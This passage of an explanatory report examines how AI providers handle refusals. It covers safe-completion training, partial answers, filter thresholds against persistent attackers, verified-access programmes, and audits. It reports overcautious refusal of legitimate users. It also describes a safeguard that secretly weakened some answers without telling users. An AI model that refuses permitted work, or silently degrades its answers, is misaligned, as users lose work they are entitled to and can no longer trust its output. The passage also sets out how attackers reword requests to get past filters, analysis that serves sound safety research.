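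GPT-5's unsafe answers were also less harmful than o3's. On the biology prompts, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. The two models differ in many ways besides the training, so the training may not explain the whole improvement.

These results are weaker evidence about overbroad refusals than they seem. In the main test of the matched models, helpfulness rose by more than a point on prompts that the grader labelled malicious, but only slightly on benign and dual-use ones. Part of this is due to the scale, which gives a bare refusal 1 and safety advice 2, so a politer refusal counts as more helpful. Some of the prompts labelled malicious were arguably dual-use, as Yuan and colleagues acknowledge, so some of the gain may have reached legitimate users.

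Safe completion can also give a legitimate user less than before. When the researchers asked GPT-5 the engineering version of the pyrotechnics question, it declined to give any figures and instead offered safety standards, a checklist for suppliers and a circuit template. o3 would have given a licensed fireworks engineer a usable answer.

The training also does not affect filters that block a request before the model can answer, and these filters caused most of the blocks in the tests of AI agents on biology tasks. A more recent method, *ALTSTEER* (2026), keeps the model's refusals and adds explanations and alternatives. A wrongly refused user would get a more polite refusal but still not get the answer.

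### Why people like partial answers

*Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested how people react to different styles of refusal. Each of 480 Americans read eight questions with prepared answers, giving 3,840 ratings in all. The questions came with an assigned motive. One participant might ask for classic jokes for a coffee-table book, and another might want the same jokes to offend people. The chatbot either refused flatly, refused with a reason, offered related information, gave a partial answer or answered in full.

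Participants liked full answers best. Partial answers lowered ratings such as satisfaction and willingness to use the system again less than half as much as flat refusals did. The ratings depended most on whether the response matched what the participant expected, and hardly at all on the assigned motive.

The partial answers in this experiment were deliberately vague and gave no sign that anything had been left out. Participants may have liked them partly because they didn't notice a refusal. An unnoticed omission does little harm when the subject is jokes, but a scientist could build an experiment on a protocol with a missing step. Participants were also role-playing, so they had no use for the answers. Someone who needs to know a safe dose would probably be less content with a vague reply.

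GPT-5's answer about the pyrotechnics was more honest because it stated what it left out. Users might rate such an answer lower than a vague one but still be better off with it. Researchers could test this by giving people real tasks and the same partial answers, with or without a sentence stating what is missing, and comparing how well they do.

Developers who use standard *reward models*, which grade answers during training, may unintentionally discourage partial answers. Zheng and colleagues tested six reward models and found that they often ranked partial answers below every other kind of refusal. The nine chatbots in the study, all now old, seldom gave partial answers.

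### Narrower filters and persistent attackers

Filters cause many of the refusals that safe completion can't reach, so providers also try to make them more precise. They can't just loosen a filter until legitimate users stop complaining, because an attacker can try many wordings and needs only one to work. If a filter catches a share *c* of disguised dangerous requests, and each attempt is independent, an attacker who makes *k* attempts gets at least one through with probability

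1 − *c*^*k*.

To illustrate the effect on everyone else, suppose the filter gives each request a risk score and blocks those above a cut-off. The scores of harmless and dangerous requests each follow a bell curve, and the centres of the two curves are four standard deviations apart, or five with a better filter.

| Dangerous requests caught | Attacker succeeds within 20 tries | Harmless requests blocked | Harmless requests blocked by the better filter |
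|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 64% | 0.9% | 0.04% |
| 99% | 18% | 4.7% | 0.4% |
| 99.9% | 2% | 18% | 2.8% |

A persistent attacker will usually get past a filter that catches 95% of dangerous requests, which is why Anthropic uses a wide safety margin. Lowering the first filter's cut-off to catch 99.9% makes it block about 20 times as many harmless requests. The better filter gives the same protection with less than a sixth of the wrong blocks, but takes longer to build.

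Limiting attempts can partly replace a wide margin. If a provider suspends accounts after five blocked attempts and its filter catches 99% of harmful requests, an attacker succeeds about 5% of the time instead of 18%, unless they open more accounts. But honest users also retry after a refusal, so a strict limit would suspend some of them.

Anthropic's published figures, such as the 85% cut in biology fallbacks, don't separate the two kinds of error, so they can't show where its current filters fall in such a table. On security, Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) acknowledges that the company's generally available models "block most cyber work", while Anthropic tries to reduce false positives on secure coding.

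### Checking who is asking

No filter can distinguish a defender from an attacker if they send identical text, so providers also offer verified access. In October 2026, Anthropic divided its programme for security work into three levels, described in its *Cyber Verification Program*.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main work allowed | Incident response, malware analysis, checking vulnerabilities | Authorised test attacks, writing exploits | Authorised test attacks on systems such as power grids |
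| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None; the US government takes part in the review |

At every level, Anthropic prohibits extortion, election interference, physical damage, mass destruction of data, and attacks that knock a service offline. It also prohibits any request with a stated malicious purpose. Approved users may still be blocked by mistake, as some were under the earlier version of the programme.

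Defense Access covers the kind of log analysis that Hugging Face needed in July, and open-source maintainers such as Ng's team can apply for it. But two days is a long wait during a break-in, so a company has to apply before it needs the access. On most products, it also has to switch the access on after approval.

Some conditions protect against stolen accounts. Organisations must replace their *API keys*, the codes that let software use the model, at least every seven days, so a stolen key soon stops working. From December 15, Defense Access no longer permits long-lived keys. These rules make sense when criminals are buying resold access, but they give a small organisation more to set up.

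Biologists need separate approval, because the cyber programme leaves the biology filter unchanged. Anthropic gives life science professionals a more permissive biology filter on its Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models through its Life Sciences Verification Program. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* names the two programmes as the routes to the company's strongest model for security and biology.

OpenAI's biology programme is harder to enter. According to OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, it is for selected institutions that already have a service agreement, which request an application through their account representative. Approved institutions get more detailed answers on dual-use subjects, but OpenAI still blocks help with weapons. The company concedes that its standard safeguards cause "high friction" for some researchers. The virologist in Taiwan whose university had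 no institutional account could not have used this programme.

### Who gets left out

Independent security researchers can apply for Anthropic's lowest level, but not for the two that allow more offensive work. Students are not among the groups Anthropic lists, though a university can apply as an organisation. People on free plans can't apply. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation needs at least a year of business registration and two certified testers, among other evidence. These requirements are easier to meet in countries where certification is common and affordable.

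Lower prices don't remove restrictions on use. Anthropic's *Expanding our support for scientists* (2026) announced 10,000 free or discounted one-year subscriptions for scientists around the world. A virologist in Lagos might now be able to afford Claude but would still need approval to use it for much of their research.

Verified access could make the ordinary filter worse for people outside the programme. Suppose that 90% of legitimate specialists and 1% of attackers pass the check. The ratio of specialists to attackers would then be 90 times as high as before among verified users, but only about a tenth as high among everyone else, because most of the specialists have left and nearly all the attackers remain. Under the provider's blocking rule, that strengthens the case for refusing everyone who is left, including the student and the small laboratory.

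This effect will be weaker if many legitimate users never apply. Someone who loses ten minutes to a block once a month has little reason to spend two hours on an application. The programmes therefore suit full-time specialists better than nurses who occasionally ask about overdoses.

They also give providers more power. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that AI companies now help decide which defenders can use the most advanced tools, and that access to models has become a competitive advantage for security firms. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. A firm that builds its work around the programme could lose access if Anthropic misjudges its activity.

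Verification also reduces users' privacy. Individual applicants to the cyber programme must show a government-issued photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Techzine's *Anthropic may require identity verification for Claude use*, which covers the company's wider identity checks for consumers, reports that Anthropic may store a scan of the ID, a photo or video, and measurements of the face. The cyber programme also requires most members to let Anthropic retain their data. People who avoid questions because they fear what the log might reveal are likely to be more afraid if it is tied to their ID.

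### Safeguards that users could not see

Fable 5's launch in June tested what happens when a provider doesn't tell users that a safeguard is affecting their answers. The model's cyber and biology filters were visible, but another safeguard weakened answers to requests aimed at developing frontier language models without telling users. Anthropic had disclosed this in the system card, the technical document that accompanies a model's release.

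*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) describes a "huge outcry" among users. Anthropic apologised and told Wired it had "made the wrong tradeoff". Requests affected by the policy would now fall back to Opus 4.8, like other refused requests, and developers using the API would get a reason for each refusal. Willison welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop this category of refusal entirely.

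Hiding the safeguard let Anthropic target it more narrowly, with very few false positives. This helped legitimate users but also reduced their trust.

If 5% of answers are poor for ordinary reasons, a safeguard that affects 0.03% of traffic, as Anthropic expected, would cause only about 1 in 170 poor answers. But that average covers all users, most of whom never train a language model. If the safeguard weakened 3% of the answers given to a researcher who does, it would cause 3 in 8 of the poor answers they received. The researcher couldn't tell which ones it had weakened, so they would have reason to doubt every poor answer.

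Safeguards are harder to probe when they secretly weaken an answer instead of visibly blocking it. An attacker who is blocked knows immediately that a wording has failed, but one who gets a weakened answer has to check it. A programmer can often do that by running the code, while a novice following a biological protocol might not discover the problem until the experiment fails. This is the best argument for secrecy in the most dangerous fields. However, a legitimate laboratory given the same weakened protocol could lose months of work.

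The effect on self-censorship is harder to predict, and nobody seems to have measured it. Users can't learn to avoid a subject from refusals they never see. But once they know that a provider secretly weakens some answers, they may avoid anything close to the restricted area. Penney's theory predicts this, since uncertainty is one of the conditions that make people more cautious. A visible fallback shows users more clearly where the limit is, though they may still read too much into a single notice.

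An experiment could separate these effects. Participants would first write down the questions they planned to ask, and all of them would use the same unrestricted model. Researchers would tell half of them that the system marks every weakened answer, and the other half that it may weaken answers without saying so. If the second group sent fewer of their planned questions, the policy's secrecy would explain the difference, because nobody's answers would have been weakened.

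### Appeals, audits and paired tests

Providers need to know which refusals were wrong before they can correct them. An appeal would let a user ask a person to review a blocked request. In the earlier example of a million requests, the filter wrongly blocked about 10,000. If one in a hundred of those led to an appeal and each review took five minutes, one reviewer could handle all 100 appeals in about eight hours.

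A decision on an appeal would often come too late for the person who appealed, but it could help correct the filter. Anthropic already invites feedback on its safeguards, and rejected applicants to its cyber programme can reapply after seven days, but neither gives a user a decision on a particular block. Appeals also have the same selection problem as complaints, and an attacker might use them to learn the filter's limits.

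Random audits avoid most of the selection problem. Suppose a service receives 10 million requests a month and blocks 100,000. Reviewers examine 1,000 of the blocked requests, chosen at random, and judge 900 harmless. About 90,000 blocks (0.9% of all requests) were therefore wrong, give or take 2,000.

That overall rate can be low even when the filter wrongly blocks a large share of requests in one field. If 600 of the 900 harmless requests in the sample concerned biology, the filter wrongly blocked about 60,000 biology requests. If the service received only 200,000 biology requests that month, that is about 30% of them. Providers should therefore publish false-positive rates for each subject, along with the share of dangerous requests missed, since a provider could bring its false-positive rate to zero by switching the filter off.

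Paired tests, such as the protein-design benchmark's matched prompts, measure both errors together. Researchers can also change only the wording of a harmless request to see how much the filter relies on alarming words.

Another kind of paired test runs one model with and without its safeguards. Anthropic has published such a comparison for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which are the same underlying model. On a benchmark of scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%, and Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervened. The average effect on that benchmark was small, but a toxicologist could be affected far more. Anthropic reports scores for Mythos 5.2 but not Fable 5.2 on protein design and cybersecurity, where the filters matter most.

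### Matching the remedy to the behaviour

The best remedy depends on what users would otherwise do. No study of these remedies followed users long enough to show a change in behaviour, so the table relies on inference.

| What users do | Remedy most likely to help | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Give up | A partial answer that names what is missing and suggests alternatives | Doesn't help someone who needs the missing part |
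| Stop asking | Visible safeguards and a notice when the filter improves | Doesn't remove the fear of being watched |
| Reword | A narrower filter, or a notice showing which text triggered the block | The notice would help attackers too |
| Switch | Verified access to the stronger model | Too slow in an emergency, and closed to many users |

A precise notice would help most when the user didn't write the text that triggered the filter. The programmer who kept retrying a one-word edit could have removed the offending file if the system had identified it. Providers could limit the risk by naming the file or message but not the words that triggered the filter. Determined attackers could still narrow down those words by trial and error, so this would work best for subjects where a single success does limited damage.

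Of the ways users respond to refusals, switching to another model is the one verified access can best prevent, but users have to find approval more useful than keeping a second model ready. A security team that already runs GLM-5.2 may see little reason to submit documents for approval and change its login systems. Anthropic's programme will be more attractive for work that open-weight models can't yet do, which is also the work where a mistake in vetting would be most dangerous.

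A provider could tell users who stopped asking after a refusal that a question it previously refused would now get an answer. It would be safer to message only users who opt in, because a reminder that the company still has the question on file could frighten the people it is meant to reassure.
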